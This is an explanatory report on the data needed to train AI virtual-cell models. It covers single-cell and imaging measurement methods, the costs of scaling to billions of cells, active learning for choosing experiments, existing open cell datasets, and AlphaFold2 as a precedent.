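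With kidney cells, the researchers would pack the guides into disabled viruses and add so few viruses that most infected cells received only one guide. Several days later, a machine would seal each cell into a droplet with a bead carrying a DNA tag, or barcode. Inside the droplet, the cell bursts, and the barcode attaches to the cell's RNA copies and guide. A sequencing machine reads the mixture, and software uses the barcodes to sort the readings by cell. If a cell's readings include the guide for HNF4A, that cell had HNF4A switched off. Treated and untreated cells grow in the same dish, so they share most of the conditions that would otherwise cause batch effects.

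Perturb-seq has the same limits as all single-cell RNA sequencing. GEN's *Virtual Cells Go Multiscale to Predict Complex Biology* (2026) puts coverage at about 1,500 genes per cell. Averaging over many cells recovers more genes, but only if all of those cells had the same perturbation. Separating the cells also loses information about where each one was among its neighbours.

Drugs are harder to test this way because a drug added to a dish reaches every cell in it, so each drug and dose needs its own well. The measuring company 10x Genomics (2025) advertises that its current system can process 100 million cells a week, but from only 384 samples. Testing 2,280 drugs at a single dose would therefore take six weeks, even if each well held very few cells. Ginkgo Datapoints, a company that generates biological data, tested about that many drugs at a range of doses with a method that averages over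 all the cells in a well. GEN reports that this method captures nearly 10,000 genes per condition but hides differences between cells.

For genetic screens, cost is a tighter limit than speed. *PerturbPlan* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026), a tool for designing these experiments, uses 2025 prices of $0.086 for each captured cell and $0.374 for each million sequencing reads. Its example designs cost about 12 cents a cell. *Perturb-Multimodal* (Saunders, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower preparation cost of less than one cent a cell when a single kit handles 2.56 million cells, but sequencing is extra. Another way to save is to put several perturbations in each cell, or several cells in each droplet, and separate their effects by computation. *Scalable genetic screening for regulatory circuits using compressed Perturb-seq* reports that this gave a roughly tenfold saving on 598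 immune genes, with the same accuracy. The computation relies on each perturbation affecting relatively few genes, which is less true of central transcription factors such as HNF4A.

The number of cells per gene determines how many effects the researchers can see. Replogle's study had about 200 cells for each gene. Niu and colleagues calculate that the study had an average 24% chance of detecting a 25% change in another gene's RNA count. Two studies with fewer targets and about 1,000 cells per target had chances of 62% and 79%. Repeating Replogle's experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a 20% change would take 13.9 million cells and $1.7 million for a single cell line. Missed effects are a particular problem for AI, because a model may learn that one gene has no influence on another when the experiment was too small to detect the influence.

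### Image-based pooled screens

An image-based pooled screen starts with a similar pool of cells. Researchers stain a few structures, such as the nucleus and the internal skeleton, and photograph every cell under a microscope. They identify each cell's perturbation without moving the cell, by adding fluorescent chemicals that reveal the letters of its guide or barcode one at a time. *Genome-scale CRISPR-Cas9 screening in stem cells* explains that using enzymes to copy the barcodes many times makes them bright enough to read at low magnification, so one screen can cover millions of cells.

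The photographs come first, so researchers can film living cells before killing them to read the barcodes. *NIS-Seq enables cell-type-agnostic optical perturbation screening* contrasts this with single-cell sequencing, which cannot follow a process over time. A film could show whether a kidney cell without HNF4A shrinks within hours or detaches from its neighbours after three days.

These screens already cover the whole genome in some cell lines. *A genome-wide atlas of human cell morphology* (2025) describes three screens that together disabled more than 20,000 genes in over 30 million cells. But the images show only what the researchers stained, and they often aren't enough to tell which of several possible faults made a cell swell. The most detailed public account of what Biohub wants to measure is a 2025 plan by its data team, which was then still part of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative.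 The plan, *A path towards AI-scale, interoperable biological data* (Aevermann, Califano and colleagues), singles out these screens as a key resource for linking molecular changes to a cell's appearance.

### Spatial transcriptomics

Spatial transcriptomics measures RNA in a thin slice of tissue and records where each molecule was. Some machines capture the RNA on a surface covered with position tags and then sequence it. Others leave the RNA in place and add fluorescent probes that light up in a different pattern for each gene. *Spatial AI in cancer* (2026) reports that the sequencing machines cover most genes but blend the signals of neighbouring cells, while the imaging machines can distinguish single cells but detect only the genes for which somebody has designed probes.

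This gap is closing fast. According to *A practical guide for choosing an optimal spatial transcriptomics technology* (2025), one of the main imaging machines allowed a custom panel of up to 1,000 genes. In September 2026, 10x Genomics (2026) began shipping Atera, which it says covers more than 18,000 genes. The Allen Institute, one of Biohub's partners, is among the first users. *From Molecular Visualization to Spatial Landscapes* (2026) warns that manufacturers' figures are weaker evidence than independent tests and that performance varies by tissue.

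10x Genomics says one Atera machine can process up to 1,600 square millimetres of tissue a week. If each cell covers about 200 square micrometres of the slice, that is about 8 million cells a week, less than a tenth of what the company advertises for separated cells. Laboratories pay by the slide, often thousands of dollars each, so the price per cell depends on how tightly the cells are packed in the tissue.

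Most spatial data come from unperturbed tissue. *Simultaneous CRISPR screening and spatial transcriptomics reveal intracellular, intercellular, and functional transcriptional circuits* describes Perturb-FISH, a method that combines perturbation with spatial measurement and can show how an altered cell affects the normal cell beside it. So far, the method measures only a preselected set of genes.

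### Cryo-electron tomography

Biohub already runs the CryoET Data Portal, a public collection of images from cryo-electron tomography. After freezing a cell, a technician usually uses a beam of charged atoms to thin it to a slice about 0.15 micrometres thick, so that electrons can pass through. The image can show individual molecular machines at work, such as ribosomes, which assemble proteins.

An image might span a square micrometre, which at that thickness is about one twelve-thousandth of the volume of a typical cell, and shaving the cell destroys the rest. A good microscope costs millions of dollars and makes perhaps a few hundred such images a day, so nobody could use it to test 20,000 genes in 400 cell types. The technique also captures only a single moment, and labelling the molecules in a crowded image takes a lot of work. It will probably provide detail on a few hundred well-chosen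 conditions, which a model could use to learn how molecules fit together.

### Microscopy of living tissue

Only this last method leaves the cells alive throughout. Aevermann and colleagues name light-sheet microscopy as a way to do it. A thin sheet of light enters the tissue from the side and makes one layer glow. A camera records that layer, then the sheet moves to the next, and the cycle repeats after the last layer. Each layer is lit only briefly, so the light does less damage than in an ordinary microscope and filming can go on for hours or days.

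The cells must usually carry fluorescent labels, and a microscope can distinguish only a few colours, so researchers can follow a handful of molecules instead of thousands of genes. Light also scatters in thick tissue, which is why researchers often use transparent animals. Biohub's Zebrahub combines films of developing zebrafish embryos with RNA measurements from embryos of the same ages. In OpenCell, a related Biohub project, researchers attach fluorescent tags to proteins in cultured human cells, photograph where each protein goes and identify the proteins it binds to.

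Biohub says its new microscopes will image "millions to billions of cells in living tissue". It has not published their speeds or prices, and in April it still described them as under development. Storing the images would be expensive. If a three-dimensional image of one cell took up a megabyte, images of a billion cells would take up a petabyte, and imaging each cell 1,000 times would produce 1,000 petabytes. Aevermann and colleagues put the fee for downloading data from a commercial cloud at about $50,000 a petabyte, so downloading the full dataset once would cost about $50 million. They propose leaving data where laboratories produced it and transferring only the parts a model needs.

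### Why RNA counts are not enough

Cystic fibrosis shows what RNA measurements can miss. The most common mutation behind the disease changes a protein that carries chloride through the cell's outer membrane. Cells still copy the gene and make the protein, but it misfolds, and nearly all of it gets stuck inside the cell and is destroyed. The RNA count can look almost normal even when the cell has lost the protein's function. An image of where the protein sits would show the fault.

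Location matters for healthy proteins too. GEN, citing the Human Protein Atlas, reports that roughly 60% of human genes encode proteins found in more than one cell compartment, often with a different function in each.

RNA counts are also of little use for tracking change over time, because readings from different times come from different cells. Suppose a third of the cells have died by the third day. The earlier readings may include both cells that would have died and cells that would have survived, with nothing to tell them apart. In *4 strategies for scaling biological data for AI-based discovery*, Ambrose Carr, who leads Biohub's data team, similarly argues that researchers need to watch cells and tissues change because they cannot explain how disease occurs from a static snapshot.

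Saunders and colleagues tested how much imaging adds. They disabled 202 genes, including the mouse version of HNF4A, in scattered liver cells of living mice. From neighbouring slices of the same livers, they sequenced about 55,000 cells with a single perturbation and imaged about 79,000. Of 406 guides, 109 clearly changed the cells' RNA and 84 clearly changed their appearance. The sizes of these effects had a correlation of only 0.5, so each method detected changes that the other missed or measured poorly. Noise accounts for part of the difference. Three of the 50 control guides, which should have had no effect, seemed to change the cells' appearance, while none seemed to change their RNA.

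Some kinds of data may deserve more money than others. Aevermann and colleagues expect models to improve when they combine kinds of data, as AI did when it combined text with pictures, but they call this a hypothesis. Hani Goodarzi of the Arc Institute told GEN that "a cell is not only its RNA", but he also pointed out that language models became powerful on text alone. One kind of measurement may improve a model a great deal if it is good and cheap enough to collect in huge amounts. Emma Lundberg, co-director of the Human Protein Atlas, worries that "we're scaling what we can and not necessarily what we should". She has a stake in the answer because she also co-founded a company that builds models from many kinds of data.

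A mixed collection of data is useful for training only if something connects its parts. Biohub's 2025 plan calls for most experiments to include a shared type of tissue. A model could then learn how images of that tissue correspond to its RNA counts and apply the relationship to other samples, much as laboratories can compare results by using their untreated cells as a common reference.

### From hundreds of millions of cells to trillions

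Rives gave Reuters no calculation for his estimate that an accurate model will need billions and eventually trillions of cells, but numbers of this size appear as soon as one counts the possible experiments:

cells needed = perturbations × cell types × conditions × cells per experiment

Testing each of 20,000 genes in 400 cell types under 10 conditions (such as different nutrients or stages of inflammation), with 100 cells per experiment, would take 8 billion cells. Testing all of the roughly 200 million pairs of genes in the same cell types under one condition would take 8 trillion. The table shows what these designs and two others would cost at 12 cents a cell.

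| Design | Cells | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every gene singly, 400 cell types, 10 conditions, 100 cells each | 8 billion | About $1 billion |
| 10,000 active genes singly, 400 cell types, 10 conditions, with Niu and colleagues' 80% chance of detecting a 20% change | 56 billion | About $7 billion |
| Every pair of genes, 400 cell types, one condition, 100 cells each | 8 trillion | About $1 trillion |
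| Every set of three genes, one cell type, one condition, 100 cells each | 130 trillion | About $16 trillion |

The cheapest design would use about three-quarters of the roughly $1.3 billion that the partners have promised for future work, leaving little for microscopes. It would also measure only 100 cells per experiment, half as many as Replogle's study, which missed most moderate effects. That may be tolerable for training, because a model can combine weak signals from many similar experiments, but it would be a poor basis for a claim about any single gene.

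Perhaps half of the genes in a cell type are already off, so the experiments can skip them. This halves the first design to 4 billion cells and cuts the number of gene pairs by three-quarters. But the prices assume that the laboratory already has the cells. GEN reports that less than 1% of known human cell types can be made reliably enough for use in cell therapy. Experiments don't need cells as pure as therapy does, but many of the 400 types would still be hard to grow, and some can't yet be grown at all.

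Speed is a smaller obstacle for billions of cells. At 100 million cells a week, the first design would take 80 weeks. The 8 trillion cells would take more than 1,500 years on the same equipment, and buying more machines would not reduce the cost. To measure all the pairs for $1.3 billion, the cost per cell would have to fall more than 700-fold. Even with the tenfold saving from compressed Perturb-seq, measuring them would cost about $100 billion.

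Imaging is limited instead by microscope time. *A platform for multimodal in vivo pooled genetic screens reveals regulators of liver function*, an earlier version of Saunders and colleagues' study, considers 20,000 perturbations in tissue with 100 cells for each. Capturing those 2 million perturbed cells would require imaging about 20 million, because most cells in the tissue carry no perturbation. At 100,000 cells a day, one microscope would need 200 days for a single organ under a single condition.

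Biohub's 2025 plan was much smaller than any design in the table. It called for 250 million cells with altered genes and 70 million treated with drugs. At 100 cells per experiment, the 250 million would be enough for 2.5 million experiments, about 3% of the 80 million in the first design. They would cost around $30 million at current prices. The new money should allow much more, but Carr wrote that measuring everything is probably beyond current technology and "certainly beyond the capability of any single entity".

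Researchers therefore cannot measure everything, and even a trillion well-chosen cells would leave out nearly all combinations of three or more genes. The plan can work only if researchers choose a small share of the experiments well and a model trained on that share can predict the rest. Existing models have had limited success at this so far.

### How a model can choose the next experiment

Jin Xin of BGI described what machine learning researchers call active learning, a cycle in which a model's predictions guide the next round of experiments. After each round, the model predicts the result of every experiment not yet done and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A scoring rule then ranks these experiments, and the laboratory runs the highest-ranked batch.

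The simplest rule is to choose the experiments whose results the model predicts with the least certainty. Suppose a team trains three copies of a model from different random starting points and uses each to predict the kidney transporter count after HNF4A is switched off. If the copies predict 2, 7 and 12, the existing data don't settle the question, and the experiment is worth doing. If they predict 38, 39 and 39 for actin, measuring it again would add little information.

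Uncertainty alone is a crude guide, because some uncertain results have no bearing on anything else. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions*, derive a formula that includes both considerations. For a test that either finds an effect or does not, the expected improvement in the model's other predictions is

value = r(1 − r) × average of (p₁ − p₀)²

Here r is the probability that the test finds an effect. For each remaining experiment, p₁ is the probability of an effect there if the test finds one, and p₀ is the probability if it doesn't. The first part is largest when r is one half, which is when the result is hardest to guess. The second part is large when the result would change many other predictions.

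Suppose the kidney experiment has r = 0.5, and its result would shift every other prediction by 0.4. Its value is 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04. Repeating the HNF4A experiment in liver cells from a new donor might have r = 0.95 and shift the others by 0.1, for a value of about 0.0005. The kidney experiment's value is about 80 times higher, regardless of its result. But these probabilities come from the model, so if it is confident in a wrong prediction, the calculation will undervalue the experiments that would correct it.

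Zhang and colleagues use a related idea in a program that adjusts its own scoring rule during a screen. It scores each candidate by adding a correction learned from earlier rounds to the predicted chance of a hit, meaning an effect of the wanted kind. One screen has few rounds, so the program also hides batches of results it already has and trains on them as if they were new. Across eight genetic screens, it had an average rank of 1.63 among eleven methods and came first on four. The screens were already complete, so the program only looked up stored results, which is much easier than running new experiments.

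Finding hits is also a different goal from Biohub's. A drug company may want the ten genes that most reduce inflammation, while a general model has to be accurate about ordinary genes too. *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* (2026) is closer to Biohub's problem because it tests methods that choose perturbations to make a model more accurate. The model predicts RNA changes in mouse immune cells from images of the cells. The paper's proposed method beat the other adaptive methods, but there were only 514 perturbations to choose from, and the six rounds measured 40–50% of those available. Biohub will have results from only a few per cent of the single-gene experiments and almost none of the pairs.

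The procedure is also hard to start. *MechPert* (2026) points out that a model needs an initial dataset before its uncertainty estimates mean much, and proposes using a language model's knowledge of biology to choose the first experiments. The evidence on whether language models then learn from the results is mixed. Zhang and colleagues cite one study in which scrambling the results did not change what the tested AI agents chose next, and another in which real results led to more discoveries than prior knowledge alone.

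*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) says that researchers in its field still select perturbations mainly by rules of thumb and convenience. Biohub will also be under pressure to choose what is convenient, because some cells are much easier to grow than others. Aevermann and colleagues intend to use the performance of Biohub's models to guide which kinds of data it collects next, but their plan doesn't specify a scoring rule or what share of the budget will go to experiments chosen this way.

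Each round of a real screen takes weeks or months. If a round took three months, five years would allow 20, and each would have to include thousands of experiments chosen together. A rule that scored experiments separately might pick thousands of near copies of the same uncertain case, so the batch also needs variety. Picking part of every batch at random would be wise too. Random experiments can expose errors that the model's uncertainty estimates miss, give a fairer test of its accuracy, and keep an open dataset from being shaped entirely around the weaknesses of one organisation's model.

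## The Billion Cells Project and other existing cell datasets

The Billion Cells Project is an earlier, smaller version of what Biohub now proposes. It supports separate research groups that measure cells with similar equipment, and combines their results into one open resource for training AI models. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative launched it on 6 February 2025, according to 10x Genomics' *Chan Zuckerberg Initiative Launches Billion Cells Project* (2025), and it is now part of the Virtual Biology Initiative.

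### What the Billion Cells Project has produced

10x Genomics and Ultima Genomics supply most of the technology. 10x makes the system that tags each cell's RNA, and Ultima makes the machines that sequence it. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *CZI launches Billion Cells Project with 10x Genomics, Ultima Genomics* credits them with lowering the cost, though the project also promotes their products. Scale Bio, which makes a competing kit for tagging cells, joined in April 2025. Psomagen, a laboratory services company, began work for the participating researchers that month (Psomagen, 2025).

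By April 2026 the project had 17 parts, at institutions including Stanford University, Columbia University, ETH Zurich and the Genome Institute of Singapore. The first datasets were to include mouse and zebrafish cells as well as human ones.

The largest contribution so far comes from Alex Marson's laboratory at the Gladstone Institutes. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Genome-scale perturb-seq in primary human CD4+ T cells*, switched off 12,748 genes, one at a time, in a type of immune cell that coordinates the body's response to infection. These were primary cells, taken directly from four blood donors. Marson explained in *Launching a Draft Version of the First Installment* that the team measured the cells at rest and at different times after stimulating them. Gladstone Institutes reports that the team screened 33.4 million cells and kept 22 million.

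A draft came out in December 2025, ten months after the project's launch and eight months before the journal *Cell* published the final study on 28 August 2026. Rives's aim of a first dataset within about a year looks realistic for a dataset of this size. But the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Scaling Cellular Perturbation Technologies* also lists a grant to Marson for mapping the same kind of T cell with Perturb-seq, so his team may have done some of the preparation before the project began.

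Biohub has not announced a running total for the project. The largest contribution as of August was the T-cell dataset, with about 22 million cells, or 2.2% of a billion. If each of the 17 projects had made one contribution by then, the total would have been at most 374 million cells, and probably far fewer. To reach a billion, the projects would have to average 59 million cells each, nearly three times the size of the T-cell dataset.

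The project's budget is not public either, but other figures give a rough range. Quality checks removed about a third of the T cells. At that rate, getting a billion usable cells would mean measuring about 1.5 billion. This would cost $180 million at the 12 cents a cell implied by the designs of Niu and colleagues. It could cost nearer $20 million with the cheapest preparation that Saunders and colleagues describe and fewer sequencing reads per cell. Discounts from the technology partners could reduce either figure. Even $180 million is about 14% of the $1.3 billion that the initiative's partners have promised for future work. A billion cells is therefore affordable, but finding a billion that differ in useful ways is harder.

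### Collections that describe cells at rest

CELLxGENE, which Biohub also runs, is the main open library of single-cell data. Its curators add standard labels for tissue, cell type and disease to datasets that laboratories have already published. *CZ CELLxGENE Discover* (Abdulla, Aevermann et al., 2024) reported 93 million unique cells in the library. The November 2025 release had more than 125 million, according to K-Dense's *cellxgene-census skill*, a guide for AI agents that use the library.

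The same release held more than 217 million cells in total. This number is higher because one cell can appear both in the original study and in later atlases that reuse it. Repeats were already common in 2023, when the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Census data releases* listed 63 million human cells, of which 36 million were unique. The number of unique cells is better for comparing datasets, since a second copy of a cell adds no information.

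Tabula Sapiens, another Biohub project, is much smaller but more controlled. It sampled many organs from the same donors, so researchers can compare a person's liver and kidney cells without genetic differences between people affecting the result. The Human Cell Atlas is a far larger effort, with more than 3,900 members in over 100 countries, and releases its maps organ by organ. Its *Human Gut Cell Atlas (HGCA) v1.0* combines data from 24 studies and 265 donors. Specialists met twice to agree on names for its 94 kinds of cell, slow work that model developers would otherwise have to do alone.

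### Collections that include perturbations

Tahoe-100M, which Tahoe Therapeutics released in February 2025, records how cancer cells respond to drugs. X-Atlas/Orion, from the drug developer Xaira Therapeutics, records what happens when researchers lower the activity of almost every gene in two human cell lines. Its 8 million cells were about a threefold increase over earlier public releases, not the eightfold jump that Research & Development World described, because Replogle's 2022 study had already measured more than 2.5 million.

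The Arc Institute's atlas is a compilation that began with Tahoe-100M and scBaseCount, a collection of public datasets that AI agents found and processed in the same way, according to *Arc Virtual Cell Atlas launches, combining data from over 300 million cells* (2025). By September 2026, scBaseCount alone had more than 502 million cells, mostly at rest, from 27 species, according to *Virtual cells*, a review by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026).

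| Dataset | Cells | Cell types or lines | Perturbations | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CELLxGENE | Over 125 million unique | Hundreds of types | Few; mostly cells at rest | Any use with credit (CC BY 4.0) |
| Tabula Sapiens | Nearly 500,000 | More than 400 types from 24 tissues | None | Same licence, through CELLxGENE |
| Human Cell Atlas, gut map | 944,390 | 94 types | None | Public download |
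| Tahoe-100M | 100.6 million | 50 cancer lines | 379 drugs at three doses | Any use with credit (CC BY 4.0) |
| X-Atlas/Orion | 8 million | 2 lines | More than 18,000 genes in each | Free download |
| Arc atlas | Over 600 million, including Tahoe-100M | 75 tissues, plus cell lines | Mainly those in Tahoe-100M | Free download |
| Billion Cells Project, T-cell dataset | 22 million | 1 primary type | 12,748 genes, at rest and after stimulation | Open and free |

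Adding up the second column would overstate the amount of data. Ma and colleagues warn that CELLxGENE, scBaseCount and the Arc atlas draw on some of the same studies. The overlap can also make test results unreliable, because a developer might train a model on one collection and test it on another without noticing that both contain some of the same cells.

### How 100 million cells become 379 drugs

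Tahoe-100M is effectively much smaller than its cell count suggests. Parse Biosciences' *Scaling Single Cell Discovery to 100 Million Cells* describes the design. Technicians mixed 50 cancer cell lines in equal parts and put the mixture into small wells on 14 plates. They treated each well with one drug at one of three doses, or with an inactive liquid as a control, and collected the cells after 24 hours. Software later identified each cell's line from small differences in DNA.

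The design has 56,850 possible combinations of 379 drugs, three doses and 50 cell lines. The final dataset covers 56,829 of them, with an average of nearly 1,800 cells per combination, counting the controls. Published descriptions often list about 1,100 drugs, and Ma and colleagues repeat that figure, but it appears to count each dose separately, since 379 × 3 = 1,137.

The number of independent treatments is even lower. All 50 cell lines in a well receive the drug from the same drop, and a typical well supplied about 75,000 of the final cells. If a robot added twice the intended dose, all 75,000 readings would be wrong in the same way. Only a comparison with a second well given the same drug and dose could reveal the error, because averaging within the well would preserve it. Two of the 14 plates were repeats, so most treatments had no second well for comparison.

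The extra cells still helped to detect drug responses. As Parse Biosciences discarded more cells from one plate, it detected fewer of the genes that had responded to the drugs. But with a fixed number of cells, measuring each response more precisely means measuring fewer responses. The T-cell study had about 575 cells for each gene in each of the three conditions in its public record. With that many cells per combination, 100 million cells would have covered about 175,000 combinations, three times as many as Tahoe-100M did.

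### Larger datasets in 2026

Newer projects have mostly moved in that direction. In the table, an experiment is one perturbation in one cell line or condition, and each dose of a drug is a separate experiment.

| Dataset | Status | Cells | Experiments | Cells per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe-100M | Released 2025 | 100.6 million | 56,829 | About 1,770 |
| T-cell dataset | Published 2026 | 22 million | About 38,000 | About 575 |
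| Tahoe, Arc and Biohub | Announced January 2026 | Over 120 million | 225,000 | About 530 |
| X-Atlas/Pisces | 2026 | 25.6 million | About 91,000 | About 280 |
| Illumina Billion Cell Atlas | In progress | 1 billion planned | 10 million planned | 100 |

Xaira Therapeutics' *X-Atlas/Pisces* has a quarter as many cells as Tahoe-100M but 1.6 times as many experiments. It covers seven cell contexts, including resting and stimulated leukaemia cells and stem cells turning into several other types. Two of the seven match the cell lines in Orion and together contain about 8 million cells, so roughly 18 million of the cells in Pisces seem to be new.

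The dataset that Biohub is funding with Tahoe and Arc will have only a fifth more cells than Tahoe-100M but four times as many experiments. Biohub (2026) calls these "drug–patient interactions" and says each of the three organisations is contributing millions of dollars. At 12 cents a cell, the measurements would cost about $14 million in total, which is consistent with contributions of that size.

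The largest project, Illumina's Billion Cell Atlas, is not open. Illumina, the leading maker of sequencing machines, started it in January 2026 with the drug companies AstraZeneca, Merck and Eli Lilly. It plans to switch 20,000 genes both on and off in 250 kinds of cell. By 16 July it had sequenced more than 350 million cells, according to Illumina (2026). If quality checks remove a third of these, as they did from the T-cell data, about 230 million will be usable.

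Illumina's speed shows that one company can use the technology to produce data on hundreds of millions of cells in well under a year. Biohub's 17 projects belong to many laboratories with their own questions, so they will probably take longer but may cover more unusual and interesting biology. Illumina's dataset may also make it harder for Rives to raise money from pharmaceutical companies, because three of the largest already have access to it and may see little reason to pay for a public dataset with much the same purpose.

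### What the existing data leave out

Most cells in existing datasets come from cancer cell lines because these lines are cheap and behave much the same in every laboratory. Tahoe-100M, Pisces, the T-cell dataset and two other large screens of blood cells together contain about 160 million cells. Roughly 70% are from cancer lines and only about 21% are primary human cells.

All of those primary cells came from blood, which is easy to collect. One of the two other screens, which Ma and colleagues describe, exposed 9.7 million blood cells from 12 donors to 90 signalling proteins. The other, *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function*, targeted 7,664 genes in T cells. Neither screen helps much with the kidney transporter from the earlier example. Pisces does include HEK293T, a line scientists grew from fetal kidney half a century ago, but it has few of the specialised functions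 of an adult kidney cell, so a label such as "kidney" can make a dataset look more complete than it is.

Researchers can also study tissues that are difficult to grow by working in living animals. In *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*, Shi, Korshunova and colleagues (2026) applied the method in mouse brains. Cells there keep their normal neighbours, though a mouse's response to losing a gene can differ from a person's.

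Data on combined genetic or drug perturbations are rarer than data on primary cells. The standard public dataset on pairs of genes has about 91,000 cells and covers 131 of some 200 million possible pairs. Researchers have tested far more pairs of drugs, and Ma and colleagues list a collection that began with 437,932 such experiments. But those experiments mostly measured whether the cells survived, so they provide little information about which genes responded.

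Changes over time are almost as poorly covered. Tahoe-100M has only a single reading at 24 hours, so it cannot distinguish a gene that a drug affects directly from one that changes later as a consequence. It also misses responses that fade within a day. The T-cell dataset is better because it includes more than one time point after stimulation. Gladstone Institutes reports that the connections between genes differed considerably between resting and stimulated cells, and Marson argues that a model trained on one context will perform poorly in others.

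### Whose cells they are

A cell line carries the DNA of the one person it came from, so Tahoe-100M represents at most 50 people, all of whom had cancer, and Pisces represents at most six. The T-cell study improves on cell lines by using cells from donors, but it had only four. If 5% of people carry a genetic variant that changes how their cells respond, there is an 81% chance that none of four random donors has it.

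*A genome-scale single-cell CRISPRi map of trans gene regulation* repeated a screen in stem cells from many donors and found that the effect of suppressing a gene varied between donors, partly because of differences in their inherited DNA. A virtual cell trained on data from a few people could therefore be wrong for many patients, even if it is accurate for those few.

Collections of resting cells are broader. CELLxGENE had data from more than 15,000 human donors in 2023. But cell atlases still draw heavily on people of European ancestry, and having many donors does not by itself correct that. The Human Cell Atlas' *Frequently Asked Questions* lists covering human diversity as an aim, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (2024) has paid researchers to collect samples from people of more varied ancestry. Biohub could apply the same policy to perturbation experiments, and blood cells would be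 a practical place to start.

### Quality control and reuse

Cells that pass the usual checks can still be misleading training data if the perturbation did not work. In the 7,664-gene T-cell screen, 79% of the guides clearly lowered the activity of their target gene, as did 72% in a similar screen. The rest appeared to leave it unchanged. Treating cells with those guides as perturbed would obscure the gene's real effect in a model's training data.

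The strength of a perturbation also varies between cell types. In Pisces, the typical target gene lost 85% of its activity in liver cancer cells but only 48% in HEK293T cells. If a gene seemed to matter more in the liver cancer cells, the reason could be biology or the stronger perturbation. Xaira reports these percentages for each screen. Biohub should require them for each gene, so that developers can correct for the difference or leave out failed experiments.

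To show that Tahoe-100M was reproducible, Parse Biosciences compared a million cells from each of two plates with the same drugs and found that the cells grouped by cell line, regardless of plate. This rules out a large batch effect. But cancer lines differ so much from one another that the cells would probably group correctly even if a mild drug's measured effect differed between plates. A stricter test would compare the drug effects measured on each plate.

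Free access has encouraged reuse. Tahoe-100M had more than 250,000 downloads in its first year, according to Biohub, although one user or automated program can account for many downloads. The licence on AWS's *CELLxGENE Discover Census* page allows both commercial and academic use. Biohub also publishes a long-term version of the data every six months, so researchers can repeat an analysis on the same cells.

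The form of the data matters as much as the licence. Xaira's processed files for Orion take up 521 gigabytes, which a university laboratory can handle. Its scientists told Research & Development World that they released the processed files because most academic groups would struggle with the much larger raw files. The processed data is easier to use right away, but recalculating the counts, which helps when combining datasets, requires the raw files. If Biohub published both versions, small laboratories could start with the processed files while a few well-equipped groups reprocessed all the raw data together.

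## Protein structure prediction as the precedent

When Biohub launched the initiative, it justified spending so much on new data partly by citing the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of proteins' three-dimensional shapes. Google DeepMind used the archive to train AlphaFold2, which in 2020 learned to predict most proteins' shapes from their sequences, a problem biologists had worked on for about 50 years. Biohub hopes that open measurements of cells will lead to a similar advance.

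### How open data and a blind contest led to AlphaFold2

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, and its sequence is their order. In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded protein could return to its working shape unaided, so the sequence must largely determine the shape. But finding a protein's shape in a laboratory takes months to years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021).

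Scientists have deposited structures in the Protein Data Bank since 1971. It had 13 in 1976, 507 in 1990 and 13,583 in 2000, according to RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*. By 2021 it had about 175,000, covering roughly 100,000 different proteins. PDBj's *PDB Reaches a New Milestone* reported 250,441 in early 2026. When AlphaFold2 appeared, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* found that only 35% of human proteins matched any entry, and many of those entries covered just a fragment.

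Sequences are much easier to collect because scientists can read them from DNA. One database that AlphaFold2 used held 2.2 billion of them, many from microbes in soil and seawater. Related sequences contain clues about a protein's shape. Suppose two amino acids with opposite electric charges touch in the folded protein and help hold it together. A mutation that reverses one charge would push them apart, so the mutation is more likely to survive if the other charge reverses too. Across thousands of species, the two positions will tend to change together, even if they are 100 places apart in the chain. *Starting at Go* describes this as one of the ideas researchers turned to around 2010, when it had become clear that calculating shapes from physics alone would not be accurate enough.

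AlphaFold2 first searches for proteins related to the one being predicted and aligns their sequences. It builds a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and refines it repeatedly, using the aligned sequences and geometric constraints. For example, if amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. A second stage turns the table into positions for the atoms, and the program feeds the result back through both stages several times. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy fell substantially with fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that having more than about 100 helped only a little.

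Researchers could tell that AlphaFold2 worked because a fair test already existed. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) have collected proteins whose shapes laboratories have solved or will soon solve but have not made public. Competitors get only the sequences, usually with three weeks to respond, so nobody can train on the answers. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids in the right place. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021) explain in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* that a score of 70 means the overall shape is correct, and a score above 95 means the prediction is as good as an experiment.

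| CASP round | Best median score on the hardest proteins | Program |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 40 | Various |
| 2018 | 58.9 | First AlphaFold |
| 2020 | 87 | AlphaFold2 |

AlphaFold2's median score across all the proteins in the 2020 round was 92.4. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best program's error was 2.8 ångströms. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, later shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

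### ESMC, ESMFold2 and the ESM Atlas

Biohub has since built its own protein models with the team it took over from EvolutionaryScale. On 27 May 2026, it released two models and a database, which it calls a "world model of protein biology" (Biohub, 2026).

ESMC is a language model that Biohub trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. During training, it predicts hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence. To do this well, it has to learn much the same patterns of joint change that AlphaFold2 finds in aligned sequences. These patterns are stored in ESMC's parameters, so it doesn't need to search for related sequences for each new protein.

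ESMFold2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from ESMC's internal numbers. According to Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, skipping the search for related sequences makes it about ten times faster, though users can still supply these sequences for difficult proteins. *Protein Structure Prediction* (2026), a review of the field, cautions that the trade-off between speed and accuracy in such models varies with the kind of protein.

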